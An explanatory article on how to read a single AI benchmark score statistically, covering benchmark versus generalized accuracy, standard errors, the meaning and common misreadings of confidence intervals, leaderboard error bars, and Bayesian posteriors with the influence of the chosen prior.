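# What a confidence interval or Bayesian posterior says about a single benchmark score

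## What does a reported benchmark score estimate?

A benchmark is a set of questions, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. They usually report the result as a single number, such as 70%. Careful researchers add an error bar, a range that shows how far off the number might be. How wide that range should be depends on what the number estimates, which researchers often don't specify. This matters because people choose between models based on differences of a few points, and some AI developers set a threshold in advance and, if a model scores above it, treat the model as having a dangerous capability and add safeguards.

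### How a score comes about

The questions can be of almost any kind. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems with short answers. In SWE-bench, the model has to fix a reported fault in a real software project, which can take an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) a long time. Each such task counts as one question when the score is calculated.

Most benchmarks use exact matching, where a program checks whether the model's final answer is identical to the one on file. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching and 40.7% used nothing else. Some of the benchmarks give partial credit, 17.1% use a second language model as judge, and 13.0% use human raters. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the score is the average. Only 16.0% of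 the reviewed articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. It generates its answer one token at a time, each about the size of a short word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the picks stray from the most likely token. A different pick early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different final answer.

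Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how often a model's result on a problem changes from run to run. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a site that judges solutions automatically, and ran each model five times on every problem under each of two prompts. With the same prompt, a model on average passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents' results can also vary because the tools and users they deal with may respond differently from run to run.

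A model has a success probability on each question, which is the share of runs it would get right if it were run on that question forever. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats this probability as a fixed and generally unknown number that depends on the question, the model and the marking rule. A single run gives only a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one.

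### Seventy out of a hundred

Take a benchmark of 100 questions. A model gets one run at each and answers 70 correctly, so its score is 70%.

A benchmark score of 70% is an exact record of performance on that test, so it needs no error bar. Berk and Freedman (2001) give a parallel from social research in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*. If the staff of a shelter for abused women want to know what share of the current residents would like a restraining order, they can ask everyone and count. The result has no sampling uncertainty because nobody is generalizing to other shelters or to next year's residents. But most readers of a benchmark score also want to know what would happen next time, and for that purpose 70% is an estimate.

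"Next time" can mean the same 100 questions, or it can mean other questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give these two targets separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's expected score on exactly the questions in the benchmark. If p₁ is the model's success probability on the first question, p₂ on the second and so on, then

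benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀) / 100.

*Generalized accuracy* is the model's expected score on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. It is the average of the model's success probabilities over every question in that population, weighted by how often each question would come up.

Suppose a company's customers judge models by this one published test. The company has a second model that scored 74 on the same 100 questions, and it wants to know which of the two would score higher if a customer reran the test. Performance on new questions doesn't matter here. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers benchmark accuracy and related quantities the right target in such cases. A rerun would use the same questions, so differences in their difficulty add no noise.

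A software team might want to estimate how many of next month's programming jobs the first model will get right, when none of those jobs is on the benchmark. If the model would answer the same 70 questions correctly on every run, the company knows that the model's benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, and further runs are a waste of money. But the software team knows only that the model solved 70 of the 100 tasks chosen for the benchmark, and a different choice of tasks might have given a score of 64 or 77.

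Milletarì and Kundu point out that spending more on independent runs can make the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy as small as anyone likes. For generalized accuracy, even knowing all 100 success probabilities exactly would leave uncertainty about how the model would do on questions outside the benchmark. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a given benchmark while the evidence that it is better in general stays weak. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that this can happen with some pairs among the 22 models they tested.

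### The population behind the questions

Generalized accuracy makes sense only if there is a wider population of questions for the benchmark to represent. Miller (2024), in the Anthropic paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". In 1908 the statistician who wrote as "Student" similarly assumed a random sample from an indefinitely large population, and added in a footnote that this population "need not actually exist". *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the idea from there into econometrics, where it became standard. Survey statisticians mostly kept to finite populations that someone could, in principle, list.

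Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, gives the main reason for treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger "question universe". Readers care about the skill that a test probes, and which questions end up on the test is partly luck. A conclusion about the whole universe should still hold for a new test with the same spread of difficulty, but a conclusion about 100 particular questions might not.

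An error bar expresses uncertainty about a particular quantity. Binette and Reiter (2024) argue in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* that until an evaluator names that quantity, the target of estimation, the evaluator is merely computing metrics and talk of uncertainty has no context.

The objection is that the population is imaginary. Berk and Freedman, writing about research on crime and punishment, complain that such a population is defined circularly, as whatever population would make the data in hand a random sample. "Inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary," they write. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, are nearly as strict. They argue that standard errors and the tools that rest on them presuppose a repeatable random process, and that researchers who use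 them must argue plausibly that their sample is random or near enough. Without that argument, they say, the results are "essentially uninterpretable".

Benchmark authors can seldom argue that their questions are a random sample from a larger population. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks involved any random sampling of questions, and 7.0% relied on it alone. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of whatever data was easy to get. Using convenient data can also skew the questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on AIME questions is a poor guide to performance on problems with awkward numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, points out that SWE-bench takes all its tasks from 12 Python projects. Zhou and colleagues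 took the 100 newest public LeetCode problems on the day they collected them and later dropped one. They concede that even if the population is just the problems from that period, they took all of it rather than a random sample, so the population reading is "an idealisation".

Some benchmarks are exceptions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Binette and Reiter quote, criticizes benchmarks put together "catch-as-catch-can" but exempts those that a program generates. GSM-Symbolic is close to this. It turns GSM8K questions into templates and produces many variants of each, so there is a real set of variants to sample from, although the templates come from 100 hand-picked questions.

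It seems right that nobody has measured the uncertainty of a generalized accuracy the way a pollster measures the uncertainty of a poll. But if these 100 questions are about as good as a random draw from the kind of question the reader has in mind, then the score is probably within the interval's margin of the true accuracy on such questions. How plausible that condition is depends on the kind of question. Generalizing from the sample that Zhou and colleagues used to recent public LeetCode problems is a modest stretch, but generalizing to all of programming is a huge one.

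A toy case from Milletarì and Kundu shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. A population contains two tasks. The agent succeeds 20% of the time on the first, which comes up three times in four, and 80% of the time on the second, which comes up one time in four. Its generalized accuracy is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. A benchmark that weights the two tasks equally would have a benchmark accuracy of 50%, and rerunning it would not bring that figure closer to 35%.

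The objection mostly does not apply to benchmark accuracy. The questions can be listed, and the randomness comes from sampling tokens, which the evaluator can repeat. The evaluator still has to trust that the runs are independent. Zhou and colleagues mention, for instance, that a provider's servers might reuse stored results, and that the researchers could not check whether this happened.

### The standard error of the score

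The standard error is the usual measure of how far a score might be off by chance. It is the standard deviation of the scores someone would get by repeating the test many times, which is roughly their typical distance from their average. In the usual formula, each repeat means drawing 100 new questions from the population and running the model once on each.

The calculation is short. Write p for the generalized accuracy. A question that the evaluator picks at random and runs once comes out right with probability p, and a result of this kind (1 with probability p, otherwise 0) has a variance, the square of the standard deviation, of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. Taking the square root gives

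standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Since p is unknown, the evaluator estimates the standard error by using the observed score in its place. For a score of 70 out of 100, this gives √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6 percentage points. Because the number of questions is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. A score of 70% would have a standard error of about 2.3 points on 400 questions and 0.65 points on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark.

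The 4.6 points can come from randomness in a model's answers or in the choice of questions. Suppose two models each score 70 on a 100-question test. The steady model always answers the same 70 questions correctly and always misses the other 30, while the erratic model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. If both retake the test, the steady model scores 70 every time, and the erratic model's scores vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If each test instead uses fresh questions, drawn from a population in which the steady model can answer exactly 70%, the steady model's scores also vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, because some draws contain more of the questions it can answer.

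The standard error therefore reflects chance in both which questions were on the test and how the model answered them. With one run per question, the score doesn't show how much each contributed. This isn't a problem for generalized accuracy, where both kinds of chance matter. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error overstates the uncertainty whenever the model is more likely to answer some questions correctly than others. The true standard error of the steady model's benchmark accuracy, for example, is zero. NIST likewise notes that the simple formula gives valid ranges for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The models tested by Zhou and colleagues passed every run or failed every run on 80% of problems, which suggests that real models, at least on that benchmark, are closer to the steady one.

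The 4.6-point standard error covers only these two kinds of chance. Berk and Freedman note that a standard error measures sampling variability and does not account for bias. If the benchmark's author preferred easy questions, or some of the questions appeared in the model's training data, the 70% is too high by an amount that the formula does not include.

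## What does "95%" mean in a 95% confidence interval?

Most readers prefer a range to a standard error, and researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval. For a score of 70 out of 100, the interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

### Building the interval

As before, p is the model's generalized accuracy. If the model took many tests of 100 fresh questions, its scores would scatter around p in a pattern close to the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that averages of many independent results tend towards. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation of the scores is the standard error, about 4.6 points here, so about 95% of scores would fall within 1.96 × 4.6 ≈ 9 points of p.

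Whenever the score is within 9 points of p, p is also within 9 points of the score. So an evaluator who has no idea what p is can still report "my score, give or take 9 points", and ranges of this kind will contain p about 95% of the time. With a score of 70:

70% ± 1.96 × 4.6 points ≈ 61% to 79%.

This argument relies on two approximations. Scores on a 100-question test only roughly follow the bell curve, and the 4.6 is calculated from the observed score because p is unknown. Neither matters much here, but on small benchmarks, or when scores are close to 0% or 100%, the formula's intervals can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

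### The same model, tested many times

A computer simulation makes it clear what the 95% counts. The programmer invents a model and sets its generalized accuracy at exactly 70%, which nobody could do with a real one. The program draws 100 results, each right with probability 70%, works out the score and the interval, and then starts again, thousands of times. The true value stays the same throughout, but the interval moves. Here are five of the results that could come up, including two unlucky ones:

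| Score | 95% interval | Contains 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 56.7% to 75.3% | yes |
| 75 | 66.5% to 83.5% | yes |
| 58 | 48.3% to 67.7% | no |
| 71 | 62.1% to 79.9% | yes |
| 80 | 72.2% to 87.8% | no |

The interval contains 70% if the score is from 61 to 78, and misses it otherwise. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of right answers, a score in that range has a 95.0% chance. So about 95 of every 100 simulated tests produce an interval that contains the true value. Statisticians call this share the procedure's coverage. Someone who runs a real test sees only one row of the table, without the last column.

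Jerzy Neyman worked out the general theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). In his procedure, as described by Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, the researcher collects the data, computes a lower and an upper limit by a specified rule, and then states that the true value lies between them. The rule is a 95% confidence procedure if that statement would be true in 95% of repetitions, whatever the true value is. The researcher doesn't know the true value, so a rule that worked only for accuracies near 70% couldn't be relied on.

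Neyman wrote that we decide to "behave as if we actually knew" that the true value is inside the interval, but he did not think we should therefore believe it is. Someone who always acts on 95% intervals will act on a false statement about one time in 20, and the theory guarantees nothing beyond that.

Coverage also depends on which accuracy the interval is meant to estimate. The steady model scores 70% on every rerun of the benchmark, so the interval from 61% to 79% always contains its benchmark accuracy. The same formula has about 95% coverage for generalized accuracy and, for this model, 100% coverage for benchmark accuracy.

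### Why 61% to 79% doesn't have a 95% probability

Before the test, the limits of a 95% confidence interval depend on which questions come up and how the model answers them, and there is a 95% chance that the model's true accuracy, p, will lie between them. After the test, the limits are fixed at 61% and 79%, and p is also fixed, though unknown. The interval contains p if p is 74%, but not if p is 81%. The 95% is therefore not the probability that p lies between 61% and 79%. Neyman considered whether a researcher could make that claim about an interval already calculated, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative".

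Suppose the same model had already taken a test of 10,000 questions from the same population and scored 82%. The standard error of that score is about 0.4 points, so the model's generalized accuracy is almost certainly above 79%, outside the 100-question test's interval of 61% to 79%. The procedure that produced the interval still has 95% coverage, because coverage is an average over all the tests that might have happened. But anyone who knew about the larger test would put the probability that this interval contains the accuracy far below 95%.

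When Neyman first presented confidence intervals in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". He objected that a researcher who has computed an interval knows only that either it contains the true value or something improbable has happened. Judging between the two requires some view of which true values were likely to begin with, and Neyman had designed the method to avoid needing one.

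Coverage alone is also a very weak requirement. Morey and colleagues describe a 50% procedure that reports either every possible number or an empty range, depending on which of two measurements is larger. Similarly, a benchmark evaluator could ignore the model's answers and roll a 20-sided die, reporting "0% to 100%" on a roll of 1 to 19 and an empty range on a 20. This procedure has exactly 95% coverage for every model, but after the roll, everyone knows whether the reported range contains the true value.

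### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues call the step from "this procedure works 95% of the time" to "this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value" the *fundamental confidence fallacy*. They also name the *precision fallacy*, which is taking a narrow interval as a sign of precise knowledge, and the *likelihood fallacy*, which is believing that the values inside an interval are likely, or at least likelier than those outside. An example they adapted from older statistical literature illustrates all three.

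A 10-meter submersible has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle, and the rescuers get one chance to drop a line to it. Their only evidence of the hatch's location is two bubbles. Each bubble comes from a random point along the hull, with all points equally likely, and floats straight up to the surface.

One simple interval for the position of the hatch is the stretch between the two bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to rise on either side of the hatch, independently of the other, so they rise on opposite sides half the time. The interval therefore contains the hatch 50% of the time, wherever the submersible is, which makes this a valid 50% confidence procedure.

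If the bubbles come up 9 meters apart, at 0.5 and 9.5 meters along a line on the surface, the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5, because no bubble can start more than 5 meters from it. The "50%" interval, from 0.5 to 9.5, is then certain to contain the hatch. If the bubbles come up half a meter apart instead, at 1 and 1.5, the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6, and every point in that 9.5-meter range fits the bubbles equally well. The "50%" interval covers only half a meter of the range, so among all pairs of bubbles half a meter apart, only 0.5/9.5, or about 5%, have the hatch between them.

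The 50% is still correct as an average. A quarter of bubble pairs are at least 5 meters apart, and for those the interval always contains the hatch. For the other three quarters it contains the hatch one time in three, so the overall rate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. But the rescuers can see how far apart their bubbles are, so they have no reason to use the average. Statisticians call a group like "pairs half a meter apart" a relevant subset, which is a group that can be identified from the data and whose coverage differs from the overall figure.

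The interval's width is misleading too, because it is narrowest when the bubbles are close together, which is when the rescuers know least about where the hatch is. The interval then leaves out about 95% of the positions that fit the data.

More careful procedures don't necessarily fix this. Morey and colleagues also try the midpoint of the bubbles plus or minus 1.46 meters. Like 70% ± 9 points, this is an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. When the bubbles are half a meter apart, this interval contains the hatch 31% of the time. Another procedure takes the stretch between the bubbles and removes impossible positions. It is the best of the procedures they compare by the usual standard of confidence interval theory, which is how often the interval excludes false values. Yet it gives the same interval, 1 to 1.5, for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 as for bubbles at −3.5 and 6, even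 though the rescuers know where the hatch is to within half a meter in the second case and know almost nothing in the first.

The submersible example is contrived, but the same authors found similar behavior in an interval that psychologists use in real papers to estimate how much of the variation in an experiment's results comes from differences between the treatment groups. In an example with three groups of 10 people and nearly identical group averages, the 68% interval ran from 0 to 0.01. Such a narrow interval suggests a very precise estimate, which data from 30 people can't provide. When they made the averages slightly more alike, the interval shrank to the single value 0.

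A single benchmark score is a simpler case. If the questions are independent and each answer is marked right or wrong, two 100-question tests that both end in 70 carry the same information about p, and the answers contain nothing comparable to the distance between the bubbles. Information from outside the test, like the 10,000-question result above, can still make 95% the wrong figure.

### How often people misread them

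Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave psychologists and psychology students at three Dutch universities a scenario in which a fictional professor reports a 95% confidence interval for an average, from 0.1 to 0.4. The participants marked six statements about the interval as true or false. The instructions warned that all, several or none might be correct. All six were false, in the sense that they didn't follow from the professor's result. The table shows the share of each group that marked each statement as true.

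| Statement, in brief | First-year students (442) | Master's students (34) | Researchers (118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true average is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The true average is 0 with less than 5% probability | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true average is 0 is likely wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true average is in this range with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
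| We can be 95% confident that it is in this range | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repeats, the true average would fall in this range | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average. The first-year students, who had not yet taken a class on statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only three of the researchers rejected all six. People who rated their statistical experience more highly did no better.

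Later studies found much the same. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. About 12 of them dealt with confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in total. In a Chinese sample of 1,479 scientists, more than 90% accepted at least one false statement. The review also covers the belief that 95% of future scores will fall inside today's interval, an easy mistake to make with benchmarks. The real figure is about 83%, because a second score has its own sampling error, which makes the standard error of the gap between the two scores √2 times that of one score. Nine points is 1.96 standard errors of a score but only about 1.39 standard errors of the gap, and about 83% of a normal distribution lies within that distance of its mean.

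Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, objected that many of the Dutch respondents may have understood the interval correctly. On their reading, "we can be 95% confident" is shorthand for saying that the statement is a random pick from a collection of statements of which 95% are true, and that we have nothing else to judge it by. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, defend a similar reading with a raffle. Someone who holds one of 1,000 tickets will readily say they have a 0.1% probability of holding the winning number. A confidence interval is like a ticket with a 95% chance of winning in a raffle that is never drawn.

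The raffle is a good defense if all the tickets are alike. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), a reply that appeared online before the objection reached print, disputes this assumption. Take 10 measurements with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which give the professor's interval of 0.1 to 0.4. If someone reliable then reveals that the true standard deviation is 0.15, the interval belongs to a group of intervals, 99.8% of which contain the true value. The same interval could therefore be assigned either 95% or 99.8%. Even without that information, unusually wide intervals of this type contain the true value more than 95% of the time, and unusually narrow ones less. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many groups, each with its own long-run frequency, and the frequencies alone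 don't determine which group to use. Morey and colleagues replace "probability" with the made-up word "bunky" to show that the contradiction doesn't depend on that word.

They also went back to the survey answers. Someone using Miller and Ulrich's reading should accept the first five statements and reject the sixth, according to which the true average varies from one repeat to the next. Of the 151 respondents whom they class as non-students, seven did so. The most common pattern, at 11%, was to accept all six. Of those who accepted that the average is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability, only 51% also accepted that it is above 0 with at least 95% probability, although the second claim follows from the first on any meaning of "probability".

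This is convincing evidence that the respondents were confused, but weaker evidence that they shared a particular wrong belief. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana point out that a questionnaire with only false statements and no "don't know" option can't show whether a wrong answer was a misunderstanding or a guess. They ran their own version in Madrid, adding two statements they consider correct, and afterwards asked the master's students which items they would rather have skipped. Of the 144 who answered, 12.5% would have skipped everything, and only 10.4% stood by all their answers. Lytsy and colleagues note that other researchers dispute both of the "correct" statements.

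### What to make of 61% to 79%

A more modest reading is that the interval from 61% to 79% is roughly the set of accuracies that a standard significance test at the 5% level would not reject. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 70 or more about 4 times in 100,000, so the result is strong evidence against 50%. A model with a true accuracy of 65% would do so about 17% of the time, so 65% is compatible with the result. For this reason, some statisticians want to rename it a "compatibility interval". Morey and colleagues object that failing to reject a value is not a reason to think it's reasonable. That's true, but this reading at least doesn't claim more than the data support.

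Others, including Ian Arawjo, think the dispute matters little in practice. Arawjo is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who develops statistical software for AI evaluation. In a footnote to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), he calls the distinction "pedantic" and "largely irrelevant for practical decision-making". He notes that with large datasets, confidence intervals typically converge on the same numbers as credible intervals, their Bayesian counterparts, which do give the probability that the true value lies inside them.

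For a score of 70 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 79%. A Bayesian calculation that treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test gives a range whose ends are within about a point of those. Saying that a model's accuracy is "probably" in the confidence interval is roughly right if the benchmark is reasonably large, the score isn't near 0% or 100%, there's no other strong evidence about the model, and the evaluator would have published the interval whatever the result.

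Leaderboards often break the last of these conditions. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of exactly 70%, each takes its own 100-question test, and a headline reports only the winner. A score of 79 or more gives a 95% interval that excludes 70%. Any one model has about a 3% chance of scoring that high, but the best of 20 does so about 44% of the time. The winner's interval therefore contains its true accuracy only about 56% of the time. The formula is still correct, but reporting only the winner selects a relevant subset, so a reader who applies the 95% to the winner will be overconfident.

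### Reading a printed error bar

Many benchmark papers report no error bar. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. Arawjo cites the 16% as the share of papers that "conducted any statistical tests", but the original category also includes papers that only estimated uncertainty, so the share that ran a test could be lower. The experts also didn't always agree. On 46 papers that two of them read, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covered papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't show how AI companies report the scores of their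 own models.

Arawjo looked at company charts in 2026 and found that error bars were becoming more common. He writes that nearly all of them extend one standard error to each side of the score. For a score of 70 out of 100, that is about 65.4% to 74.6%. Since 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean, such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. A reader who mistakes one for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is. In his opening example, GPT-5.5 appears to be the clear winner because its bar doesn't overlap with the others, but the bars do overlap when he roughly doubles them to show 95% intervals.

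Whether two error bars overlap is a crude test of whether two models differ. If two equally good models answer separate sets of questions, their scores will differ by at least two standard errors, enough for one-standard-error bars to just touch, about 16% of the time. 95% intervals just touch when the gap is almost four standard errors, and equally good models would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.6% of the time. So a small gap between one-standard-error bars is weak evidence of a real difference, while two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is quite well established.

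This assumes that the reader knows what the error bar shows, which charts often don't make clear. Arawjo found that Scale AI's leaderboard labels its plus-or-minus figures only as a "range". Epoch AI's interactive charts identified the bars as standard errors in only two views of the data. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without giving a confidence level. The only report he found with 95% intervals was from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It labeled the intervals clearly, but the bars were so faint that he could barely see them.

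When the label is missing, a reader can often work out what an error bar shows from the score and the number of questions. For 70 out of 100 with one run per question, a bar of about 4.6 points on each side is one standard error, and a bar of about 9 points is a 95% interval. A bar of 2 points is too narrow to be either, at least for generalized accuracy. It probably measures only how much the score changes when the model answers the same questions again. Anthropic's wording suggests a bar of this kind, because a bootstrap estimates variation by drawing repeatedly from the recorded results, and drawing "within problems" resamples the runs but keeps the questions fixed. Such a bar can be suitable for benchmark accuracy, but it leaves out the variation from which questions were on the test.

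## What does a Bayesian posterior say that a confidence interval does not?

Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian posterior gives the probability that a model's accuracy lies in a given range, but the evaluator has to decide before the test which accuracies are plausible.

### From a prior to a posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a probability measures how strongly someone should believe something, given the information they have. A model's accuracy is a fixed number, but an evaluator who doesn't know it can still assign a 30% probability to it being above 72%. The evaluator begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible accuracies before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test result to give a *posterior*, the distribution after the test.

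Bayes' rule is easiest to follow when only a few accuracies are possible. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model's accuracy is 60%, 70% or 80%, and considers each equally likely. The model then gets 70 of 100 questions right.

| Accuracy | Prior | Chance of exactly 70 right | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33.3% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 70% | 33.3% | 8.7% | 85% |
| 80% | 33.3% | 0.5% | 5% |

For each accuracy, the evaluator multiplies the prior by the chance of the observed result, then divides by the total of the three products so that the posterior adds up to 100%. In symbols, with p for the accuracy,

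P(p | data) = P(data | p) × P(p) / P(data).

The vertical bar means "given". P(p) is the prior, P(p | data) is the posterior, and P(data) is the total probability of the data. P(data | p), taken as a function of p, is the likelihood.

Real accuracies can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the prior has to be a curve. For questions marked right or wrong, the convenient choice is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a curve whose height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). The likelihood of 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones is proportional to p^70 × (1−p)^30. Multiplying the two only requires adding exponents:

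p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) × p^70 (1−p)^30 = p^(a+70−1) (1−p)^(b+30−1).

If the prior is a beta curve, Beta(a, b), the evaluator adds the 70 right answers to a and the 30 wrong answers to b. The posterior is then another beta curve, Beta(a + 70, b + 30).

A *uniform* prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1), so a score of 70 out of 100 gives the posterior Beta(71, 31). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), here 71/102 or 69.6%. It is slightly below 70% because the uniform prior acts like one extra right answer and one extra wrong one. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) gets a 95% credible interval the standard way, by cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of the posterior. That leaves 60.4% to 78.1%.

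### What the evaluator can now say

The evaluator can say that the model's accuracy has a 95% probability of being between about 60% and 78%. Many researchers in the Dutch survey wrongly read a confidence interval this way, but this is the correct reading of a credible interval.

The posterior also gives the probability that the accuracy is above any threshold the reader chooses. With Beta(71, 31), that probability is 84% for a threshold of 65%, 48% for 70% and 12% for 75%. A reader who needs an accuracy above 75% can use the 12% directly, whereas the confidence interval shows only that 75% is inside it.

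A posterior can also include other evidence. If the same model had already scored 82% on 10,000 questions, as in the earlier example, a Bayesian evaluator would add those 8,200 right and 1,800 wrong answers to the prior. After the 100-question test, most of the posterior would lie between about 81% and 83%.

The posterior also depends on what was actually observed, which would have helped the rescuers looking for the submersible. If they treat every position of the hatch as equally likely beforehand, bubbles half a meter apart give a central 50% credible interval 4.75 meters wide, and bubbles 9 meters apart give one half a meter wide. The interval is now narrower when the bubbles locate the hatch more precisely.

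These probabilities all depend on the prior and on the assumed model of the data. The beta calculation assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population, with one run each, so the p in Beta(71, 31) is generalized accuracy. Beta(71, 31) is much too wide as a posterior for the steady model's benchmark accuracy, because that model would answer the same 70 questions correctly every time.

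A posterior can also be far too narrow if its model wrongly describes how the data arose. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used only language models' repeated ratings to estimate how often the models misjudge answers, then checked the estimates against human labels. A calculation that treated repeated ratings as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. On one dataset, its intervals were about 12 times narrower than those from a calculation that allowed the ratings to be correlated. Even with correlated ratings, the 95% credible intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true rate in only 57% of settings on the harder dataset.

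### How much the prior matters

Now suppose the evaluator expected an accuracy of about 60%, perhaps because the model's predecessor scored that. A Beta(30, 20) prior has a mean of 60% and carries the same weight as 50 questions with 30 correct answers. If the model then answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the posterior is Beta(100, 50). Its mean is 66.7%, a weighted average of the prior's 60% and the test's 70%, with twice the weight on the test because it has 100 questions to the prior's 50. The 95% credible interval is about 59% to 74%.

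The next table applies five priors to the same 70 out of 100.

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that accuracy is above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 69.6% | 60% to 78% | 12% |
| Centered on 60%, worth 10 questions | 69.1% | 60% to 77% | 9% |
| Centered on 60%, worth 50 questions | 66.7% | 59% to 74% | 1% |
| Centered on 60%, worth 200 questions | 63.3% | 58% to 69% | under 0.1% |
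| Centered on 80%, worth 50 questions | 73.3% | 66% to 80% | 33% |

The interval's ends move by only a few points between most rows, but the probability in the last column goes from under 0.1% to 33%. The prior affects the probability of values far from the score much more than it affects the middle of the posterior, and safety decisions often depend on those probabilities. With the prior worth 200 questions, the interval doesn't include the model's score.

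The uniform prior is a choice, like any other prior. It gives a 10% probability to an accuracy above 90% and the same to one below 10%, which few people would believe about a new model on a well-known benchmark. Whether a prior is uniform also depends on the scale. Someone interested in p², the chance that the model gets two independent questions right, might treat every value of p² as equally likely. That gives a 75% prior probability that p is above 50%, whereas a uniform prior on p gives 50%.

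### Where a prior can come from

The obvious source for a prior is an earlier version of the same model. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, also suggest using a base model's results for a fine-tuned version, or a full-precision model's results for a compressed copy. They tested the idea on eight simulated models, each a set of 30 questions with known success probabilities. They changed each model slightly to mimic an update, then measured how well a few runs of the updated models recovered their true ranking. Counting the old models' results as extra runs helped when the updated models had few runs of their own. With 16 old runs per question, the prior made the ranking less accurate once the updated models had more runs, because it kept pulling the estimates towards the old models. The paper leaves tests on real models to future work.

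A prior can also come from results on related tests, though the evaluator then has to judge how closely performance on the two tests is correlated. Either way, a prior based on past results can be biased in a predictable direction. New models are usually better than their predecessors, so a prior centered on the predecessor's score tends to pull the estimate too low. On a test for a dangerous capability, an estimate that is too low makes the model look safer than it is.

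So it matters who chooses the prior. Developers often test their own models, and a developer who wants a low estimate can find a reason to choose a low prior. Hariri and colleagues list choosing a convenient prior as a possible misuse of their method, and ask anyone who uses a custom prior to document it. Fixing the prior in writing before the test would help, ideally with the agreement of someone who has no stake in the result.

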